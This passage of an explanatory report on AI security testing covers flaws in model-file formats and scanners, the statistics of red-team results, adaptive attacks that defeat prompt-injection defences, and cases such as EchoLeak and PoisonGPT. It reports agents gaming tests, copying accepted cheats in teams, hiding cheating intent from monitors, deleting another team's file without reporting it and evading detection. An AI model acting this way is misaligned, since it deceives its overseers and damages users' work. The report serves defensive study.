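The developers have fixed all six flaws. Google's security team initially declined to act on the third Keras flaw, saying that it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security boundary and that "models are code". The Keras team fixed it anyway.

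Before this work, the CVE list had one entry for Skops and none for Keras's safe mode. A clean CVE scan of Keras would have been accurate, but the list had no safe-mode entries because nobody had yet reported such a flaw to it. All the flaws now have identifiers, and current versions include the fixes, but many people don't have a current version. In the three weeks after the first Keras fix, a version from 2023 was downloaded 1.1 million times.

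The researchers then tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would catch files that exploited the flaws. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded one undisguised example for each, with the site's permission. They also uploaded five Keras models for comparison, four of them harmless.

Hugging Face combines the verdicts of several scanners and shows the most severe one. It labelled three of the six attacks "Unsafe". A fourth never got a final label because one scanner didn't finish. The other two used Skops, a format Hugging Face had introduced as a secure way to share models. Hugging Face labelled both "Safe", although none of the scanners supported the format. One scanner had reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site treated both results as clean.

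The site also labelled two of the harmless models "Unsafe" because they contained a layer with custom code, even though that code did nothing. One file per attack is too few to calculate a detection rate. But when no scanner can read a format, a single file wrongly labelled "Safe" is enough to show that the label can't be trusted for that format.

### What users believed

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruiting them through social media and direct contact. To avoid influencing the answers, they didn't tell participants that the study was about security. Sixty-two people took part, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 specialised in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity, and 11 in related fields.

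The respondents saw four short programs that loaded a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch, one with its restricted loader off and the other with it on. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be running each program, from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort. They could choose reasons from a list that included security risks, biased data and ethical concerns, or write their own.

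With safe mode off, the average comfort rating was 4.5, and 44 respondents (83%) worried that the model might run arbitrary code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8, and only eight (15%) worried about this. Four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, so only four of the 44 non-specialists mentioned it. For PyTorch, turning on the restricted loader raised the average from 5.9 to 7.0 and reduced the number worried about arbitrary code from 28 to 13. The effect may have been smaller because PyTorch calls its setting `weights_only` instead of safe mode, or because the researchers told respondents that they would have to get the model's code separately.

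Both increases were statistically significant. In answer to a separate question, 39 of the 53 respondents (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

Unusually, the survey measured people's confidence as well as the tools. Some of the extra comfort was justified, because safe mode does block the simplest attacks. But most respondents stopped worrying about malicious code altogether, although the researchers knew of three ways to run it despite safe mode. If the answers reflect what respondents believed, their confidence was false.

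Respondents gave reasons only for discomfort, so someone who felt fairly comfortable might not have mentioned a risk they knew about. Seeing two programs that differed in a single setting may also have encouraged people to rate them differently. Nobody loaded a model, so the survey doesn't show what people would do. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and the statistical tests don't make them representative. The researchers describe the results as indicative only.

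The question about sites with scanners is harder to interpret, because respondents may have been thinking of Hugging Face's general reputation. Nobody showed them a "Safe" label and asked what they thought it covered, so the survey can't establish how many people believe that a clean scan also rules out a backdoor in the weights.

### What even a perfect scanner would miss

Even a scanner that flagged every file containing malicious code and no others would pass a coding model that someone had trained to leave out password checks. This result would be correct, since the file contains only numbers, but it means the scanner's sensitivity to this kind of backdoor is zero.

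A scanner that runs the model has the same limitation if it monitors only the computer. ModelShield gives a language model a made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, but it doesn't assess the answer. Insecure code in an answer makes no such requests until somebody runs it. Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes any malicious instructions but preserves the weights, including whatever an attacker has trained into them. A digital signature can confirm who published the file, but not what the model has learned.

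A company that downloads a model should still scan the file, or preferably choose one in the safetensors format, because malicious code can take over a machine regardless of what the model has learned. But it should record the result as "no malicious code found in this file", name the scanner, and confirm that the scanner supports the file's format.

### Following text through an application

Static analysis has a similar limitation in applications built on language models. If an application sends text from a web form to a model and uses the answer in a database query, the analyser cannot trace the text from the form to the query, because no code describes how the model turned the text into the answer.

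Analysers can still check the code on either side of the model. In July 2026, GitHub announced such a check for JavaScript and TypeScript in version 2.26.0 of CodeQL, its widely used analyser. According to GitHub's *System prompt injection*, the check flags text from users that ends up in the developer's instructions to the model or in the description of a tool. A programmer can fix this flaw. But a clean result doesn't rule out prompt injection through an e-mail that the application properly passes to the model as ordinary input.

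*Agent Audit* (2026) treats a model's output as untrusted and looks for places where the application runs it as code, passes it to the operating system or puts it in a database query. This approach can find a dangerous design without predicting the output.

Tracing a path from a model's input to a dangerous operation is harder. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that established analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat a model's answer as a source of untrusted data, so they miss every path that goes through the model. The researchers tested the opposite approach, which assumes that every input affects the answer, on 353 pairs of a model input and a dangerous operation in the same application. Human reviewers judged that an attacker could get from the input to the operation in 110 of the pairs. The approach caught all 110, but 69% of its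 alarms were false.

Their own tool, PRISM, uses several language models to judge whether the input visibly affected the answer, then uses one to check whether the answer reaches the dangerous operation. Depending on the model used for the second step, it found 88 to 94% of the real paths, and 70 to 74% of its alarms were correct. In a separate test on six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an AI assistant, it flagged every vulnerable version and passed every repaired one. That test was small, and the researchers had selected the cases they could reproduce.

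*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that uses the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, to estimate which inputs affected a particular answer. When set to miss about 1% of the real connections, the tool ruled out 44 to 66% of the false ones. Only 12 to 14% of inputs had no effect on the answer, so this removed only about 5 to 9% of all inputs from consideration.

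The 1% miss rate is also an average, and it holds only if new applications resemble the ones the researchers used to set the threshold. An attacker can look for inputs that the tool handles badly, so the rate under attack could be much higher. If a missed path would let someone run commands on the company's machines, it is safer to assume that every input can affect the answer and accept the false alarms.

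## Experiments on what penetration tests and red teaming can show

Penetration testers attack a running system, so they can find problems that nobody would notice by reading its files. Much of their method also applies to AI. If a test finds no problems in the ordinary software around a model, that result means the same as it would for any other software. Red teaming applies the method to the model's own behaviour, where a test that finds no problems is much harder to interpret.

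### From a flaw to a rate

A conventional test usually gives a yes-or-no result. For example, a file that triggers the Ollama flaw will normally trigger it every time. After the upgrade, the tester can resend the file, and if no memory leaks, the flaw is gone. Yang and colleagues think such tests suit infrastructure, but they treat a model's resistance to jailbreaks as a statistical question. The tester must measure how often the model misbehaves, and after which changes to the request.

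One reason is that the software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same request may get nine refusals and then an answer. Another is that testers can't try every input. They can check every open port on a server and every field in a web form, but not every way to phrase a request or every conversation that might lead up to it.

Fixes are also harder to contain in a model than in a program, because a patch may change only a few lines, while further training changes weights that affect everything the model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used a monitor to look for signs of cheating in models' written reasoning, then made its verdict part of the reward in training. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intention,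 so anyone relying on the same monitor would have seen an improvement.

Models may also recognise that they are probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently there. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a recent model that often considered that it might be in a test.

Even deciding whether an attack has worked takes care. Yang and colleagues' tool can confirm some leaks with a canary token, a unique string that should appear in an answer only if confidential material has leaked. For vaguer misbehaviour, testers often use a program or another model as the judge, and these judges make mistakes. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of what an automatic detector flagged as cheating was honest work. After Vaid revised the detector, the figure was at most 0.6% in the next six experiments.

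### When 100 attacks fail

Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model has the same chance r of success, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n. If r is 3%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A tester who sees no success in 100 attempts therefore can't rule out a true rate of about 3%, because roughly one such test in 20 would find no jailbreak. Statisticians conventionally use one in 20 as the cutoff, so the highest rate compatible with n failed attempts and no successes is about 3/n.

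If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If all n of the testers' attempts failed and the true success rate equals the 95% upper confidence bound, an attacker who makes m attempts has a 1 − 0.05^(m/n) chance of succeeding at least once.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest compatible rate | Attacker's chance with 100 tries | Attacker's chance with 1,000 tries |
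|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But to get the attacker's worst-case chance of success down to 3%, the tester has to make about 100 times as many attempts as the attacker will.

A test's sensitivity thus depends on how often the weakness works. A test of 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of exposing a weakness that works 5% of the time, but only a 9.5% chance of exposing one that works 0.1% of the time. If the test finds nothing, that is strong evidence against the first weakness but only weak evidence against the second.

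These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. A tester may have tried 20 ideas in five wordings each. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the 100 attempts count as only 20, and the highest rate compatible with the results rises from 3% to 14%. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it or publish it.

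Making more attempts doesn't compensate for testing the wrong kinds of attack. Ten thousand attempts copied from an old list of jailbreaks give a very precise estimate of how well the model resists that list, but not of how well it resists other attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can perform far worse against a determined attacker than against a list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But developers usually test with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general search programs that are not tailored to the defence.

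Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations used adaptive attacks instead. Their programs sent a text to the defended system and used its response to improve the next text. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
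|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
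| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a standard set of fixed attacks against agents, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. A company that ran only those attacks would have concluded that the defences worked, but the fixed tests had close to zero sensitivity for detecting whether a capable attacker could get through. Training on known attacks failed for a similar reason, because the models learned to resist those attacks but not new ones.

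Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in roughly the way its developers had, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The attacker could also revise each text many times, so the 96% figure for MetaSecAlign isn't the share of an attacker's messages that get past it. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those facing detectors could see the detector's confidence score for each attempt, which a company could keep secret.

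Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if someone can defeat it with a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors. That standard seems right for a bank but may be too strict for a help desk with little to steal. They recommend detectors as one part of a defence because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, but adding more detectors didn't solve the problem.

All 12 defences try either to make a model resist attacks or to detect attacks. CaMeL, which several of the same researchers had helped design, instead uses ordinary code to limit what a misled model can do. None of the 12 works this way, so the results are not evidence against that approach.

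Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. Nasr and colleagues held a contest in which more than 500 participants collectively beat the defences in every scenario. On a selected subset of those scenarios, the automated search succeeded only 69% of the time. If that figure held elsewhere and there were no false alarms, a clean result from the search would cut the odds that people could break a defence to a little under a third of what they were before. That is far stronger evidence than a fixed list can provide, but well short of proof. The researchers argue that a test can never prove that a defence is robust, and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

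### What contests measure

The contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON, but these counts don't show which defense is stronger, because people may have attacked one more often. Larger contests also report a success rate per attempt. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run 19 public contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. Participants don't know which models they are attacking.

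In the November 2026 contest, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 tries for a 95% chance of success against the first model and about 25 against the second. That difference is useful, but it may matter little to an attacker who can automate the attempts.

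Gray Swan's data suggest that attempts are not independent. It reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, a person who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The average participant made over 1,200 attempts, yet only 1,179 people (26%) ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few tries, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, the successes were very concentrated, averaging 133 for each person who had any. If a company's own staff can't break its assistant, the reason may be that none of them is good at it.

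The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts each message from the participant, so a successful attack that takes ten messages counts as one success in ten attempts. The rate per conversation would be higher.

A success rate can also depend heavily on how many attempts it covers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 94.3% for Nemotron with 15 attempts in a separate Gray Swan test of prompt injection. The wording is unclear, but this probably means that at least one of the 15 attempts worked. If so, and if the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce the same result. Both 17% and 94% would then describe the same model accurately, so either figure would be misleading without the number of attempts.

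### Agents that cheat

An AI agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which someone asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. It may have had permission to delete every file there.

Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, which means meeting the stated measure of success while defeating the purpose of the task. Its test, published in December 2026, has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

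OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

The test is too small to separate models with similar scores. Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for any plausible error to explain, so the result would matter to a company choosing between those two models.

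An average score also doesn't show which scenarios the agent cheated in. A score of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated occasionally in many of them, or that it cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should expect the higher rate. A good score on cheating also doesn't imply a good score on anything else. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although all the models with the seven lowest cheating scores came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

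Models can distort a test by cheating on it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, but points out that such behaviour can make a model look more capable than it is. It could also mislead users who cannot easily check the work.

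AI agents also act against their users' intentions outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly did so. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something to avoid detection. Nobody knows how many runs passed without incident, so the catalogue can't show how often such incidents happen.

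### How cheating spreads

Researchers usually test one agent at a time, while companies increasingly run them in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure how much difference working in a team makes. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and was told not to write code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault.

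Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's code, in which a program labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. A tester who left out this harmless-looking sentence would have badly underestimated how often the agents cheat.

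Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' choices were therefore not independent, which matters for safety. If 16 agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, there would be a 69% chance of at least one cheat, but on average only about one agent would cheat. If the others can see that one agent's cheat was accepted, nearly all of them may cheat too.

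The size of the effect depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so these results don't settle which company's models are safer in teams.

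Catching the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid thinks agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned the label in their reasoning. But even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

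Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, without any labels. One agent in each network was placed there to cheat. In the first round after its cheat appeared, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds. In smaller teams, warnings were less effective if the record already listed the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

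The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid used a single OpenAI model for the first 14 experiments, planted the first cheat in most of them, and studied only programming problems with one faulty test. A case at Google DeepMind suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to this setup. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered a weakness in the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The agents soon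 "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

A company that plans to run agents in teams should therefore test them in teams, with the same instructions, shared files and rules for accepting work that it will use in practice. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

### What a test report can claim

Defenders of red teaming can fairly reply that it finds real flaws, and that one confirmed success is enough to prove a flaw exists. If a tester gets a shop's AI assistant to reveal another customer's orders, developers can act on that flaw, however many other attempts failed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute working with AI companies to strengthen safeguards based on its tests.

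There is also evidence of progress. AISI's testers measured how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable in some way. Time is a sensible measure because it shows how much work an attack takes, although several hours of skilled work is not much for a serious attacker.

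Suppose a team spends two weeks testing the shop's assistant and tries 20 ideas in a total of 400 attempts, none of which reveals another customer's orders. The testers can report that 400 attempts failed on a particular version of the model, with particular instructions and tools. They shouldn't conclude that the assistant is secure against prompt injection, which has no complete fix. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.75%. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers can only say that the rate is probably below 14%. They should give both figures, because the right upper limit is probably somewhere in between.

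The report should also state whether the testers knew how the defences worked, whether they changed their attacks after each failure, and who or what judged the results. It should list what the test could not have found, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody typed. If the shop later changes the model, the instructions or the tools, the figures no longer apply, and the testers should repeat the work with new attacks as well as the old ones.

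The shop can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much closing attackers' accounts would help. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries succeeds 95% of the time, while one whose account the shop closes after 20 tries succeeds about 6% of the time. Closing accounts works only if the shop can recognise failed attacks and attackers can't easily open new accounts. It doesn't limit someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

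## Cases in which the usual checks missed the problem

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the flaw or chose the attack. The six cases below involve products that people were already using or could download, so they show how problems get missed in practice. Each account covers what the usual checks would have reported beforehand, how someone found the problem, what fixed it, and whether a CVE entry helped.

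Only two of the six cases are reported to have affected real users. In the other four, researchers showed what an attacker could have done. The table begins with the most ordinary failures, which better use of older security practices would have caught, and ends with one that those practices could not have caught.

| Case | What went wrong | Effect on real users | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Servers ran commands from anyone who could reach them | Attackers took over servers | Ordinary |
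| Reused model names, 2025 | Software trusted a model's name after its owner had gone | None reported | Ordinary |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | An altered model had a near-identical publisher's name | None reported | Both |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | A spam filter disclosed its scores | None reported | Both |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An e-mail could make an assistant leak data | None, according to Microsoft | Both |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A chatbot became too eager to please | Reached ChatGPT's users | AI-specific |

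### Servers that ran anyone's commands

Ray is a free program, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads AI work over many machines. It runs any code a user submits. In 2023 Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach its control panel over the network could run code on the machines it controlled.

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in 2023. Anyscale fixed four but didn't accept that the fifth, a missing login, was a vulnerability. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run code for anyone who can reach it, so users have to keep untrusted machines away from it. The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and get only a "facade of security". That worry was reasonable, but many users left their servers open to the internet even without a login to rely on.

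The missing login received an identifier, CVE-2023-48022, and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The entry also had a "disputed" tag, which means only that the CVE Program takes no side. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that many scanners ignored disputed entries and that Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't list this one. A company with an open Ray server could therefore scan it and get a clean result.

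Oligo, which named the flaw ShadowRay, announced in March 2024 that attackers had taken over thousands of servers. Most of the groups of machines it identified were running programs that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers or gave them remote control. The machines also held database passwords and access keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face and payment accounts. Oligo found signs that the attacks may have begun in September 2023, before the flaw had a CVE entry.

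Oligo sells tools for detecting such attacks. According to TechTarget, Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. But Anyscale took Oligo's evidence seriously enough to release a free tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a Ray server (Anyscale, *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*).

This was an ordinary security failure. A penetration tester who scanned the company's internet addresses would have found the open control panel. Seeing the danger required no knowledge of AI, and a firewall rule would have fixed the problem.

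The CVE entry has been less useful than its score suggests. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is still tagged "disputed". CISA's addition to the entry lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although the missing login was part of Ray's design and not a mistake in those two versions. A scanner that looks for those numbers would not flag a server running any other version. CISA's data also records a proof of concept, but no actual attacks.

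Scanners can now detect the flaw more easily because more databases list it. But users still have no fixed version to upgrade to, as Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo point out in *ShadowRay 2.0*. In November 2025, they found new attackers exploiting the same flaw. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. Some of these were decoys set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

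In August 2026, CISA added a second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. According to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*, Ray tried to block attacks through a user's web browser by checking how the browser identified itself, which a browser can change. Version 2.52.0 fixes this, so a scanner that compares version numbers can correctly detect whether a server has the fix. The same version added a login, but using it is optional. A company could upgrade, get a clean result for the second flaw, leave the login off, and still have a server that runs commands from anyone who can reach it.

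### Models that people trust by name

Software that uses a model from Hugging Face usually requests it by the publisher's and model's names. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same publisher name and upload different models under it. Software that still requested the old name would then download the new account holder's model.

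In some cases the model's disappearance would alert users before the attacker replaced it. But if the publisher had moved the model to another account before deleting the old account, Hugging Face would redirect requests to the new location and users would notice nothing. Once an attacker registered the old account's name, the redirection would stop, and the same requests would fetch the attacker's model.

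Researchers from the security company Palo Alto Networks found that Google's and Microsoft's platforms for running models both offered models from Hugging Face whose publishers no longer had accounts there. For each platform, the researchers registered one of those publishers' names and uploaded a model with hidden code under it. When they deployed the models, the code gave them access to the environments in which the models ran. On Google's platform, this was a container with limited access to other systems, while on Microsoft's they gained initial access to the user's cloud account.

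A green tick in Google's catalogue meant Google had verified that a model could run on its platform. The tick was accurate, but it didn't mean the original publisher still controlled the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models by names anyone could register. They removed the hidden code after their tests and report no real attacks.

A company's usual checks would have been unlikely to catch this. Static analysis of its own code would give the same result before and after the replacement. The researchers don't cite a CVE entry, and one would be hard to use because the problem is how Hugging Face reassigns names. An SBOM that recorded only the publisher and model name would still look correct. A model file scanner might have detected the hidden code, depending on how the attacker disguised it.

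Careful programmers guard against the same problem in software libraries by recording the exact version they have checked. They can do this for a model by requesting a specific revision, whose identifier depends on its contents, so the request fails if someone has replaced the files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this, along with keeping copies of important models in the company's own storage. Google responded to their report by scanning its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have gone, but the researchers warned that the underlying risk remained.

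An attacker who takes over a name doesn't have to hide any code in the file. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin instead used a published editing technique to change a single fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

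According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but not that anyone had tampered with the model. A warning on a web page would also have no effect on a program that downloads a model by name.

Huynh and Hardouin edited a model to make a false claim about the moon landing, then ran the original and edited versions on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. The two versions' accuracy differed by only 0.1%, and they concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because there was no reason to expect a test of toxic language to catch a historical error. A history quiz might have caught it, but a tester can't ask about every fact that an attacker might have changed.

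No scanner exposed the model. Hugging Face disabled the account after Huynh and Hardouin announced what they had done, and there was no CVE entry. An old practice, comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original, would have countered half of the attack by showing that the two models were different. But the comparison wouldn't have revealed the false fact, and it only works if there is a trusted original. Someone who deliberately downloads a stranger's improved version of GPT-J-6B expects the hash to be different.

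### A spam filter that disclosed its scores

Proofpoint's e-mail filter for companies attached technical details to each message, including spam scores from a machine learning model. If the recipient's address didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return the message to the sender with these details still attached.

Researchers could collect the scores and use them to train their own model to imitate Proofpoint's. A spammer with such a copy could test drafts on it privately and send only those that scored well. The researchers presented this work in 2019, and it led to CVE-2019-20634, one of the first CVE entries for a flaw involving a learned model.

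That entry fits the CVE list badly. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes the affected product as Proofpoint Email Protection "through 2019-09-08", using a date instead of a version number, probably because of when the researchers did their work. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists all versions as affected. A scanner using the first description would have no version number to match, and one using the second would flag every customer, including those who had already changed their settings. NIST classified the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a category where someone studying attacks on machine learning would not look for it.

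Proofpoint considered the problem minor and scored it 3.7 out of 10. It said that nearly all its customers also used a newer system that constantly updated its scoring for each recipient, so nobody could copy it in the same way. It also said that the scores in question were an intermediate result that the product didn't directly use to block spam. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but these are specific claims about how the filter works, and the researchers had shown only that an attack was possible.

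The remedy was a change of settings rather than a patch. Customers could reject messages to non-existent addresses before they reached the mail server and stop the filter from attaching the scores. These changes make the spam model harder to copy but no harder to fool, and a patient attacker could still learn something from which messages arrived.

A CVE scan would have found nothing before the entry appeared. Static analysis probably would have missed the problem too, because the program was supposed to attach the scores. A penetration tester who examined a returned message could have noticed that it disclosed internal information, a very old kind of flaw. But to understand why the scores mattered, the tester would have needed to know that an attacker can use them to copy the model.

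The CVE entry helped in this case because it prompted Proofpoint to publish advice that customers could follow. The same report might not get an entry under the current rules on imperfect protections.

### An e-mail that could make Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs exploited this. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and place confidential information in its answer in a way that made the employee's browser send it to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

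Microsoft had several protections against this. One detected injected instructions but missed the e-mail because the text looked like a request addressed to the human recipient. Another removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers but recognised only some ways of writing a link. A third restricted which websites the browser could contact, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft service that would contact other sites on request.

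The last two gaps are ordinary web flaws. A good penetration tester could have found them without knowing anything about language models, and fixing them would have kept the data from leaving by this route. The prompt injection is specific to AI, and fixing the web flaws doesn't remove it. Aim Labs found the chain by attacking the whole product, as penetration testers do, but finding it took people who understood both kinds of flaw.

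Microsoft's customers could have done very little to prevent the attack. Ravia knows of no setting or behaviour on their side that would have stopped it, and the flaw was on Microsoft's servers, which customers' scanners don't check. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and both made it public on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Customers were therefore exposed for about four months after Aim Labs reported the flaw, even if all their own security reports were clean.

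Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral still present it as the case that made prompt injection a practical danger, and they describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. EchoLeak was a demonstration, but it showed that an attack on a widely used product was feasible.

The entry for CVE-2025-32711 appeared after the fix and required no action from customers. The copy published by GCVE (2025) has a dash in place of a version number and a tag for services that only the supplier hosts. The entry was still useful as a public record, especially for developers of similar assistants, who could check their own products for the same gaps.

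GCVE displays a widely used forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. In November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the forecast for EchoLeak was still about 7%, higher than for 94% of other entries. A security team that sorted its work by this number would put EchoLeak near the top of its list and could waste time on a flaw that no longer exists.

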